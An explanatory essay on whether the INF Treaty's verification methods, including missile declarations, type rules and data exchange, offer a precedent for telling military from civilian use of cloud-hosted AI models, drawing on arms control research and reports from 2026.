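# Checking whether a cloud-hosted AI model is military or civilian: the INF Treaty's verification as a precedent

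## The treaty, the cloud-hosted model and the question

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It also let each country check that the other had given these missiles up. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

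The dispute behind the treaty began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started deploying a new missile, the SS-20. In response, NATO offered to negotiate and planned to station American missiles of similar range in Western Europe. The treaty removed both the SS-20s and the American missiles.

Each superpower already watched the other with satellites and other remote sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means (NTM). The INF Treaty added data exchange, in which each party declared what it held and where, and on-site inspection, in which each party's inspectors visited sites named in the treaty. No earlier arms control treaty between the two countries had used such intrusive methods. The inspections ran until 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

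Researchers who worry about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to this treaty because two hostile states used it to verify a ban on weapons they both valued. Could similar methods show whether an AI model running in a data centre is military or civilian? No treaty attempts this today, so every answer is a proposal or an inference from the missile case.

### How a cloud-hosted model works

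A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Its developer trains it on a vast body of text, images and other data, using thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. The file can be copied without removing the original, so the same model can run in two countries at once.

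Developers and customers often fine-tune a model, which means giving it a further, much cheaper round of training to fit it to a particular task, such as summarising medical records. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference.

Most users never hold a model's weights. The model runs in a data centre, a building full of chips with a heavy supply of power and cooling, and the company or agency that runs the building is the cloud host. Customers connect over a network, either through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. A single data centre can use the same weights to serve a great many customers at once.

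Cloud companies also run regions for governments on separate machines from those used by ordinary customers. Regions built for classified work have no connection to the public internet. The model weights in such a region may be fine-tuned for an intelligence agency or identical to those used to serve the public.

A civilian model can therefore be easy to adapt for military work. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) suggests that an army could adapt a model fine-tuned for commercial logistics to plan its own supply chains, and that a customer-support model could be repurposed for intelligence analysis. Hickey also mentions two systems, Donovan and AIP, that were already being tested for battlefield assessment and planning.

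### Four questions

Checking for military use involves four questions: where the items are (location), how many there are (number), what they are (identity) and what people use them for (use). The rest of the argument depends on keeping these questions separate.

An INF inspector needed to know where the missiles were, how many there were and what type they were. The missiles were kept at particular bases, a person could count them, and the treaty either banned a type or did not. Use hardly mattered, because a banned missile such as the American Pershing II was illegal whether it was in a warehouse or on a launcher, whatever its owner meant to do with it.

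Suppose a cloud host declares a data centre, the number of chips inside it and the version of the model that runs there. An inspector could in principle find the building, count the chips and compare the model with the declared version, though each check has its own difficulties. Even if everything matched the declaration, the inspector would not know whether that afternoon's requests came from a hospital or from officers choosing targets. Counting copies of the model would also be less reliable than counting chips, because the model is a file and the count would be wrong as soon as somebody made another copy.

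### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states have managed to control some of these technologies but not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two properties.

One is distinguishability, or how easily an outside state can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: physical features such as size and shape, how far military and civilian development diverge, visible patterns of deployment, and how long it takes to convert a civilian item into a military one. When distinguishability is low, the other side needs more information to detect cheating, which requires better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

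The other property is integration, or how deeply a technology is built into a state's armed forces and civilian economy. It depends on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply it spreads. High integration makes it riskier to let inspectors in, because those who come to check one thing will see others. For example, an inspector in a drone factory could learn about the power systems of commercial drones and the country's capacity to build military ones in wartime.

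The two properties give four possible combinations. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies into these combinations, and some technologies moved from one to another over time.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Intercontinental missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships, aircraft, cruise missiles. Agreements possible with limited inspection or none. |
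| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material. Agreements possible with intrusive inspection. | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons, space systems since 1970. The "dead zone". |

Low distinguishability combined with high integration is the hardest case because only a close inspection can settle whether an activity is military, and that would expose more than the inspected state can safely reveal. Vaynman and Volpe place five cases in this dead zone. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems from the start.

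The history of missile talks shows how much distinguishability alone can affect arms control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles then used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. Over the next few years, space rockets grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known launch centres, while military missiles went into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets and their deployment, and little of it to better satellites.

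Efforts to set up verification for biological weapons, by contrast, failed. Some lethal biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses, and much of the equipment is ordinary industrial plant. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley also cautions that the technology explains only part of the failure, because negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention also broke down over politics, including disputes about export controls and defensive research.

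Anti-satellite weapons provide a closer test because the same governments negotiated over them and the INF Treaty. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures involved in checking one could pose an unacceptable risk. The last attempt failed during the same years that the two governments agreed on detailed missile inspections, so hostility between them cannot alone explain the difference in outcome.

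### Where the treaty and the model fall

Vaynman and Volpe do not classify the INF Treaty as the simplest kind of case. Shorter-range missiles were cheaper than intercontinental ones and served a wider range of missions, so they were highly integrated within the armed forces, and officials on both sides feared that inspectors would use their visits to observe other weapons and factories. The negotiators therefore allowed very intrusive inspections for a fixed period, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. This makes the treaty a precedent for protecting secrets during an inspection, but it offers much less guidance on separating military from civilian uses, because the missiles it banned had no civilian use.

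Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to pose both problems. They predict that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried deep in the software, and that AI will spread so widely that states will refuse to open it to a rival. A cloud-hosted general-purpose model may be even harder to check, because if a ministry and a bank send requests to the same weights, there is no separate military version for an inspector to find.

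This forecast is open to doubt. The 24 technologies in the study are all weapons or platforms that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as largely that kind of technology. Their verdict on AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases that support it. Distinguishability can also change when states alter how they deploy something, as happened with the rockets. If armed forces ran their models only in separate military clouds, a model's location would be some evidence of its use, much as a silo was for a missile. The comparison is limited, though, because turning a space rocket into a silo-based missile took time and left traces, whereas an operator can copy weights from a commercial data centre to a military one without altering either building.

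Treating "AI" as a single object also obscures how much one part of it, the cluster of chips needed for a large training run, resembles a missile base. Daley considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs, and finds that these clusters resemble missiles in some ways and biotechnology in others. A cluster is easier to monitor because it is a physical installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Yet the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a monitor who studies its workload closely enough to tell them apart will learn how a rival's best laboratory works. Of the four questions, those about location and the number of chips look fairly tractable, while the question about use is hard to answer for most of the same reasons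 as with the fermenter.

Two works directly discuss the INF Treaty as a precedent for AI. Hickey uses the treaty as a case study in how states might reduce the risk of misreading each other's models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that INF verification relied on physical measurements that have no equivalent yet for AI.

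### What governments have agreed by late 2026

Official commitments on military AI are recent and limited. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also scheduled talks on AI for November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

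Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The two leaders are further apart on wider rules. That same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

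The United Nations discussion concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some states had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to bind themselves. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

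None of these commitments, as reported, includes a means of verification. The incident channel and the crisis memorandum hardly need one, since they exist to help the two sides talk, but the Shenzhen understanding would need one badly. It limits no chips, sites or models, so an inspector would have nothing to locate, count or identify. Whether a person took part in a decision to attack depends only on how the model is used, and a satellite photograph of the data centre would look the same either way.

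## What the treaty banned, and how a military model could be defined

Inspectors can check a ban only after the parties have agreed on what it covers. The INF negotiators defined this with a list of named missiles, a method for measuring the range of any later missile, and a rule that one missile's record classified every missile of its type. A definition of a military AI model would have to work for something that has no length, weight or range and that civilians also use.

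### Named missiles, measured ranges and the type rule

The *INF Treaty*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, banned ten types of missile by name. Article III lists eight existing types: the American Pershing II and Pershing IA ballistic missiles and BGM-109G cruise missile, and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23. The two sides had different names for the Soviet missiles, so the list gives both, which prevented anyone from later arguing that an RSD-10 was not an SS-20. Article X adds two missiles that the parties had tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4.

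A list cannot cover missiles that nobody has built yet. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which put the treaty before the Senate, explains that the treaty applied to a missile if it was ground-launched, was a "weapon-delivery vehicle", and had a range within the banned limits.

Under Article VII, the range of a new type of ballistic missile was the greatest distance it had flown in tests. The range of a new type of cruise missile was the distance it could cover in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, projected onto the Earth's surface. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains why the methods differ. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so an observer can measure its range fairly easily. A cruise missile can turn in flight or stop short, so a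 single flight is weak evidence of its maximum range, and analysts also need estimates of its fuel and weight.

The ballistic rule left a gap, which senators noticed in 1988. A new Soviet missile flown once beyond 5,500 kilometres would count as a strategic weapon outside the treaty, even if every later test was shorter. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed this. The State Department later added in a letter that the treaty could still apply if the long flight had used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, but it did not say whether Moscow agreed. Russia's RS-26 later followed this pattern, flying about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012 and about 2,050 kilometres in each of its next two tests. Analysts disagreed over whether it broke the treaty.

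The type rule is also in Article VII. If a party had flight-tested or deployed one missile to deliver a weapon, all missiles of that type counted as weapon-delivery vehicles. If one missile of a type had a banned range, all missiles of that type counted as having one. Once a launcher had held or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile, every launcher of its type counted as a launcher for that missile. The White House told the Senate that this spared a party from having to prove the point for more than one missile of a type. According to the Congressional Research Service, the classification held even if the owner later altered the missile to fly a different distance or perform a different mission.

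The negotiators also considered satellites when they chose what to count. The SS-20 was kept in a launch canister, so the treaty counted each canister of that kind as a missile unless the state that held it could convince the other side that there was no missile inside.

### How little the payload and purpose mattered

In an exchange of notes on 12 May 1988, the two governments agreed that a "weapon" meant any warhead, mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy a target, including devices not yet invented. An inspector who found an SS-20 therefore did not need to know whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Each government could keep the warheads and guidance systems and reuse them in weapons the treaty did not limit.

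The treaty banned a class of weapons but did not ban the military purpose they had served. In 1988, senators asked whether the Soviet Union could still strike Europe with its intercontinental missiles. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci said it could, with some reprogramming, and that nothing in the treaty prevented either side from retargeting its strategic weapons.

Some of the treaty's exceptions did depend on purpose. The treaty did not cover rockets that nobody had tested or deployed as weapons, or missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface. It also allowed booster rockets for research, but with conditions that were easier to observe than their stated purpose. Each party could have no more than 35 launchers for these boosters, all of them fixed, above ground and at listed sites. Other exceptions covered some outwardly similar missile stages and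 launchers used only for tests.

The treaty still led to disputes over hardware that could do more than one job, as a general-purpose AI model normally can. Russia complained that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-based cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. The complaint had some basis, since the treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. Russia also objected to the Mk-41, a launcher that the United States planned to install at missile defence bases in Romania and Poland. American ships used a version of it to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the land version was different, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Mk-41 had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

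### One set of weights, two customers

Suppose a cloud host sells a freight company and an army's logistics staff access to the same general-purpose model. Both customers use identical weights, and neither has fine-tuned them. Their setups differ in what each customer adds around the model.

The freight company gives the model standing instructions to plan deliveries at the lowest fuel cost. It also gives the model data on depot stocks, road closures and delivery times, and connects it to a mapping service and a booking system. The army's instructions put speed and safety from attack ahead of cost. Its staff give the model data on ammunition stocks, brigade positions and bridge load limits, and connect it to a military supply database.

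None of these additions changes the weights, so an inspector who examined the weights would find no sign that the army uses the model. The methods for examining weights are also immature. Fujimoto and Benz note that interpretability research, which tries to break a neural network into parts that people can understand, does not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

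A treaty would therefore need some other test of what makes a model military. The test could be based on the model's owner or user, the contract behind it, its training data, its capabilities, the task it performs or its connection to a weapon.

### Defining a model by its user or its contract

Hickey classifies a system as civilian or military by who uses it. The evidence would be company registers, account records and checks on customers' identities. Ownership is the weaker part of this test. In the example, a private developer owns the weights and a private host owns the building, so ownership alone would make both the freight company's deployment and the army's civilian. Identifying the user distinguishes them correctly.

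Classifying a model by its user fails in other cases. An army hospital that books appointments with the model would count as a military user, while a private contractor that studies drone footage for the army might count as a civilian one. The freight company might also carry artillery shells sometimes.

A definition based on the contract behind a deployment might cover the contractor, because an inspector could look for military money in purchase records and invoices. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes a similar proposal for research institutions, recommending that they disclose military funding and affiliations. It also calls for international rules on when models, data and computing facilities become a "military objective", the term in the law of war for a lawful target. This makes any definition more consequential,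 because a government might accept a broad one for inspections and still not want it to determine which data centres an enemy may lawfully bomb.

A contract test distinguishes the freight company from the army only if the army buys in its own name. It misses an officer who uses a personal account and a unit that downloads a model with published weights, since neither needs a military contract. The test is also too broad, because if a defence ministry buys office software with a built-in model, even correcting spelling counts as military use.

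Export law already sorts software partly by user and use. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes "catch-all" controls on items that appear on no control list. They apply when an item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls are a working precedent for a definition based on use, but they rely on a government's power to demand documents from its own exporters and audit their records. A rival state would not have that power unless a treaty granted it.

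### Defining a model by its training data or its capabilities

The case for looking at data is that it makes one AI system different from another. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that AI's hardware and software are familiar and that what it learns sets it apart. They suggest restricting data that supports military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Brockmann adds that people who select and label a dataset often leave signs of what they want the model to do, and that many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data. For the same reason, Hickey expects an inspector to learn more from fine-tuning data than from the much larger and more general text used in the first round of training.

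Fine-tuning data can make a model significantly better at military tasks. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a small model, with about two billion learned numbers, that its developers fine-tuned to recognise military installations in aerial images. The model found roughly 97 of 203 sites, while GPT-4 and Claude, two leading general models of the time, found about 68 or fewer. An inspector who saw the training set would have good evidence of what the developers wanted the model to do, but not of who would use it.

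Other datasets are harder to classify. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence model trained on openly available American military doctrine, government documents and ten years of defence news. The model performed well on defence questions and kept competitive general abilities. A data test would classify it as military, even though a journalist or a history student could use such a model. A data test could also classify a military model as civilian, because data with a civilian origin can support targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that personal information collected to sell advertising can help a surveillance system find people.

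The test cannot distinguish the freight company's deployment from the army's. Both customers use a model with the same training history, and the army supplies its brigade positions only when it makes a request, so the definition must call both deployments civilian or both military.

Capability looks more promising, because it is the nearest equivalent to a missile's range. Evaluators could give a model a fixed set of military problems and classify it by its score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of this kind for military decision-making, tested nine general-purpose models in January and February 2026. They included GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and large open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The benchmark recorded refusals separately, because a commercial model may decline a military question that it is able to answer.

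The strongest civilian models would therefore score high and be classified as military. Hickey explains that this is hard to avoid because strategy requires long-term planning and an awareness of what others may do, and businesses want both. A small model built only to find targets would escape the military classification because its general score would be low. Measuring the computing power used in training would not solve this problem. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no existing model reached that figure at the time, and that narrow models built for a military task can outperform larger ones at that task.

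The comparison to range is also difficult because a general-purpose model has no standard design mode. The treaty could specify one for a cruise missile because engineers had built the missile to fly in a particular way. A model's score changes with the instructions, the tools and any fine-tuning, so the parties would have to agree on which version to test. If they tested only the weights, the freight company and the army would receive the same score. If they tested each complete system, the scores might differ, but the evaluators would need access to the army's data and software.

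### Defining a model by its task or its connection to a weapon

Defining a military model by the tasks it performs comes closest to what worries people about military AI. To apply this definition, an inspector would need the requests and answers, a record of the tools the model called, and often some knowledge of what happened next. The inspector could identify the customer as an army from a request to move ammunition to a named brigade. But an army or a civilian customer could ask how to send forty lorries north while avoiding weak bridges, and the model might give both the same route.

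An aid agency planning a convoy through a war zone could easily look like an army, and a military staff could look like a business if it divided its work into small, bland questions. Checks at the chip level do not solve this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure devices that would sit alongside AI chips and enforce agreed rules. It concludes that it would be hard to detect at the chip level whether a chip was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

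A connection to a weapon is the nearest equivalent to the treaty's "weapon-delivery vehicle". Inspectors could look for that connection in wiring, software interfaces, test records and the weapon's design. Hardware helps inspectors because it is specialised. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does badly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on Aegis because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. Its physical limits were evidence of American intentions that the software alone could not have provided.

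This definition leaves out many military uses. Both customers in the example would count as civilian, since neither connects the model to a weapon. An intelligence unit whose model drafts a list of targets would also count as civilian if an officer copied the list into another system by hand. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that intelligence, surveillance and targeting are the military uses with the firmest basis in actual deployments. A treaty based on weapon connections would be easier to check because it would not cover most of these uses.

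The army's use of the model differs from the freight company's only in the user, the contract and sometimes the task, and the evidence for all three lies outside the weights. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because both use identical technology and differ only in where people deploy it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also finds military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable, and expects AI arms control in general to fail.

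The example supports the premise more than the conclusion. When the weights are identical, an inspector cannot separate military from civilian models by the weights alone, but a definition could still be based on deployment, and export officials already work with definitions of that kind. An inspector would then have to study customers and their work, which states and companies have more reason to hide than a missile's length.

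### Hickey's layers, and what has changed since 2024

Hickey reaches a similar result by dividing the development and use of a model into layers and judging how distinguishable each one is.

| Layer | Component | Distinguishability, according to Hickey |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| **Model** | Generality | Falls as models become more general |
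| | Knowledge of a field | Falls as ability in key fields improves |
| | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| **System** | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| **Deployment** | Specialisation | Rises if military and civilian versions diverge |
| | Spillover | Falls if civilian advances carry over to military use |

The ratings are Hickey's judgements, not measurements. "Hardware" here means the equipment a model works with, such as a missile system. The chips in a data centre belong under computing power, which scores much lower because the same chips serve so many industries. Algorithms, in which Hickey includes the weights, score lowest because their broad principles are common knowledge while companies guard the details.

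The spillover row depends on the ratio *y*/*x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian models and *y* is the resulting percentage rise in military capability. If the ratio is close to 1, any advance in commercial AI is also a military advance, and the two are hard to tell apart.

In July 2024 Hickey considered this ratio low and said the military integration of these models was very limited, partly because they were too unreliable for many military settings. That description was soon out of date, as by October 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues described commercial laboratories that worked with armed forces to fine-tune their models on military data. In 2025 *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* found that military systems increasingly relied on public cloud services and general-purpose models. Both works describe the spillover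 that Hickey expected to make military and civilian AI harder to distinguish, though neither measures the ratio.

Hickey also wrote that every company producing frontier models (the most advanced ones) was American, and saw some protection in this because those companies restricted how customers could use their products. By early 2026 *WARBENCH* was testing Chinese models beside American ones. The Chinese models it tested were open, so anyone with suitable machines could run them without an account. A company's usage policy does little to restrict an army that has its own copy of the weights.

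### What a type rule would do to civilian models

A treaty on AI could copy Article VII by counting every copy of a model as military once anyone had tested or deployed one copy for military purposes. As under the missile rule, a state that suspected a violation would have the advantage of needing to prove only one case.

The freight company, along with every hospital, bank and school that used the same weights, would lose its civilian status on the day the army signed up. If the treaty required the parties to eliminate military models, they would have to switch off much of the civilian economy's software. The missile rule did not have this problem because civilians did not use SS-20s. Brockmann sees the same danger in export law, where controls on all widely applicable models and training data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

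The parties would also have to decide what a "type" of model is. The INF data annex gave physical measurements for each type of missile, and the two governments corrected the listed diameter of the American cruise missile before the treaty took effect. To create a new type of missile, a state had to build it and test it in flight, and the White House expected American intelligence to notice. By contrast, an army can fine-tune a model cheaply and indoors. If a type means one exact set of weights, the army's fine-tuned copy is a new type with no military record. If a type includes every model descended from the same original, the rule also covers all the versions that civilian customers have fine-tuned.

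Another weakness is that developers who publish their model's weights cannot control whether it becomes classified as military. Under the INF Treaty, each government decided which of its own missiles to test and deploy. By contrast, one foreign officer could download a Chinese model, use it to plan an exercise and thereby make it a military model everywhere. If the launcher rule were also copied, then once one chip had run the army's model, every chip of the same design would count as military, including those in the freight company's part of the data centre.

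A type rule might still change how developers behave. A company that wanted to protect its civilian business could refuse military customers or build them a separate model. By Hickey's reasoning, such specialisation would make military models easier to identify. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for a different reason, arguing that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. The main obstacle is the cost of replacing the best commercial models, which armed forces could no longer use directly. The cheapest replacement would start from a copy of civilian weights, which brings back the question of what counts as a type.

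The drafters could instead define a type as a complete deployment, with its weights, instructions, data, tools and user. That would spare the freight company, but it would also make almost every deployment its own type. Inspectors would then have to prove each case separately, and the rule would save them no work.

Another option, based on the canister rule, is to presume that a deployment is military until its operator shows otherwise. A Soviet officer could rebut that presumption by opening a canister. The freight company would have to disclose its instructions, data and customer list, and an inspector who read them all might still not know whether the crates on its lorries held shells.

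## Declarations and data exchange

In the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), an annex to the INF Treaty, each government had to tell the other how many of the banned missiles it owned and where it kept them. An AI treaty could require a similar list of data centres, chips and models, but outsiders could check only some of the entries.

### What the memorandum contained

The first version of the MOU gave each side's holdings on 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. It listed missile bases, factories, stores, repair shops, test ranges and training centres, with the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment at each. Site diagrams showed the boundaries. These three entries come from the text published by the U.S. Department of State:

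| Site | Coordinates | Missiles | Launchers | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postavy, Soviet SS-20 base | 55°09′47″ N, 26°54′21″ E | 9 | 9 | 9 launch canisters, 9 fixed structures for launchers |
| Greenham Common, American cruise missile base in Britain | 51°22′35″ N, 1°18′12″ W | 101, including 5 spares | 29, including 5 spares | 7 training canisters |
| Kolosovo, Soviet store (SS-20 entry) | 53°31′ N, 26°55′ E | 144 | 0 | 144 launch canisters |

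The coordinates of the two bases are precise to one second of arc, or about 30 metres from north to south. The MOU also recorded that the base at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands had no missiles and no launchers, a claim that inspectors could test too.

A technical section described each type of missile, with photographs. The SS-20 was 16.49 metres long with its front section, had a first stage 1.79 metres across, and weighed 42.70 tonnes in its canister. Inspectors used these figures to recognise a missile and to rule out containers too small to hold one.

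By signing, each government accepted the categories of data but took responsibility only for its own figures. No international body certified the figures. Each state analysed the data and decided for itself whether the other was complying (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

### Reconciling the totals

The MOU's summary tables list 689 American and 826 Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and 170 American and 926 Soviet shorter-range ones. The total of 2,611 is 81 fewer than the 2,692 missiles the two countries destroyed, mainly because the tables leave out 84 undeployed Soviet SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, which the MOU lists separately. Including these brings the total to 2,695.

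The remaining difference of three comes from the update both governments made when the treaty entered into force. In the table below, the November figures are sums of the MOU's site entries. The June figures come from *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American agency that ran the inspections.

| Missile | 1 November 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Change |
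|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 247 | 234 | −13 |
| BGM-109G | 442 | 443 | +1 |
| Pershing IA | 170 | 169 | −1 |
| **United States** | **859** | **846** | **−13** |
| SS-20 | 650 | 654 | +4 |
| SS-4 | 170 | 149 | −21 |
| SS-5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SS-12 | 726 | 718 | −8 |
| SS-23 | 200 | 239 | +39 |
| SSC-X-4 | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| **Soviet Union** | **1,836** | **1,846** | **+10** |
| **Both** | **2,695** | **2,692** | **−3** |

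The net change is small because larger increases and decreases partly offset each other. If the treaty had required only a total, the Americans would not have noticed that the Soviet Union had raised its count of SS-23s by a fifth.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the June update covered 2,332 missiles, launchers and other pieces of equipment at 31 American sites and 5,439 at 130 Soviet sites.

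### Keeping the list current

Most of these missiles were mobile, so a list of their locations could quickly go out of date. Every six months each government reported all the changes in its data and their net effect. Between these updates it sent notices of particular events. For example, it had to give at least 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and report the new numbers within 48 hours afterward.

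A missile's transit between permitted sites could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours after it arrived, the owner had to report the points of departure and arrival, the means of transport, and the missile's location at least once every four days during the transit. The other side learned the route only after the journey had ended.

The messages went by satellite link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes more than three dozen standard message formats that the two governments agreed on for the treaty. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, nearly all about INF, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

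The first job of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres was to pass on notices of missile launches, and the INF Treaty then gave them most of their work. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It could also take on inventory notices, although the two governments have announced it only for incidents.

### Why the list made other checks work

The treaty allowed these missiles only at declared locations or in transit until they were destroyed, and it forbade new bases. An SS-20 parked anywhere else was therefore a violation. Without the list of declared locations, a photograph of the same missile would have shown only that the Soviet Union owned an SS-20, which was already well known.

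The list also let inspectors check whether a base such as Postavy held the declared number of missiles, without having to work out how many it should have. Inspectors from both sides observed 7,681 listed items in the first two months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Satellite analysts could compare their pictures with the same entries. The White House told the Senate that the data would serve as "a baseline against which other observations can be measured".

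But inspectors could visit only listed sites, so finding an unlisted one depended on intelligence, which could fail, as it did with the SS-23 missile. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The United States did not learn of this until 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union replied that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the signing and the three countries were not parties to the treaty. The United States called this bad faith, since the Soviet Union was supposed to declare and destroy every SS-23.

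In *The SS-23 Issue*, Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, blamed American intelligence as well as Moscow. He pointed out that the Pentagon's 1988 estimate was "over 75" SS-23s. The Pentagon had so little information of its own that it readily accepted a Soviet figure of 200. Hyde was arguing against arms control treaties that he thought nobody could verify, and he repeated early reports, which proved too high, of as many as 100 missiles in Eastern Europe. But he was right that the Americans had not known about the missiles there until East Germany announced that it was destroying some. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that Moscow's allies later disposed of their missiles by their own decision, outside the INF verification system.

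### A declaration for AI

The table below sketches what an AI treaty's entry for one data centre might look like, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates, boundary diagram, two halls, 60 megawatts of power | Yes, largely from outside |
| Chips | 30,000 of a named model in Hall A, 10,000 in Hall B | Yes, with access to the halls |
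| Models | Name, version and fingerprint of the weights | Partly, with access to the file |
| Copies of the weights | Three, all at this site | An inspector could find these three but could not rule out a fourth elsewhere |
| Military tenants | Defence ministry, all of Hall B | Partly, if the ministry has its own hall. Hardly at all if it shares machines or rents through a contractor |
| Other customers | A freight company, a hospital and 2,000 more | Hardly, without the host's records |

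The fingerprint is the result of a calculation on the weights file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, so a state could declare its models without revealing their weights. An inspector with access to the file would repeat the calculation and compare the result with the declared string. The inspector would need a further test to show that the model answering customers' requests uses this file.

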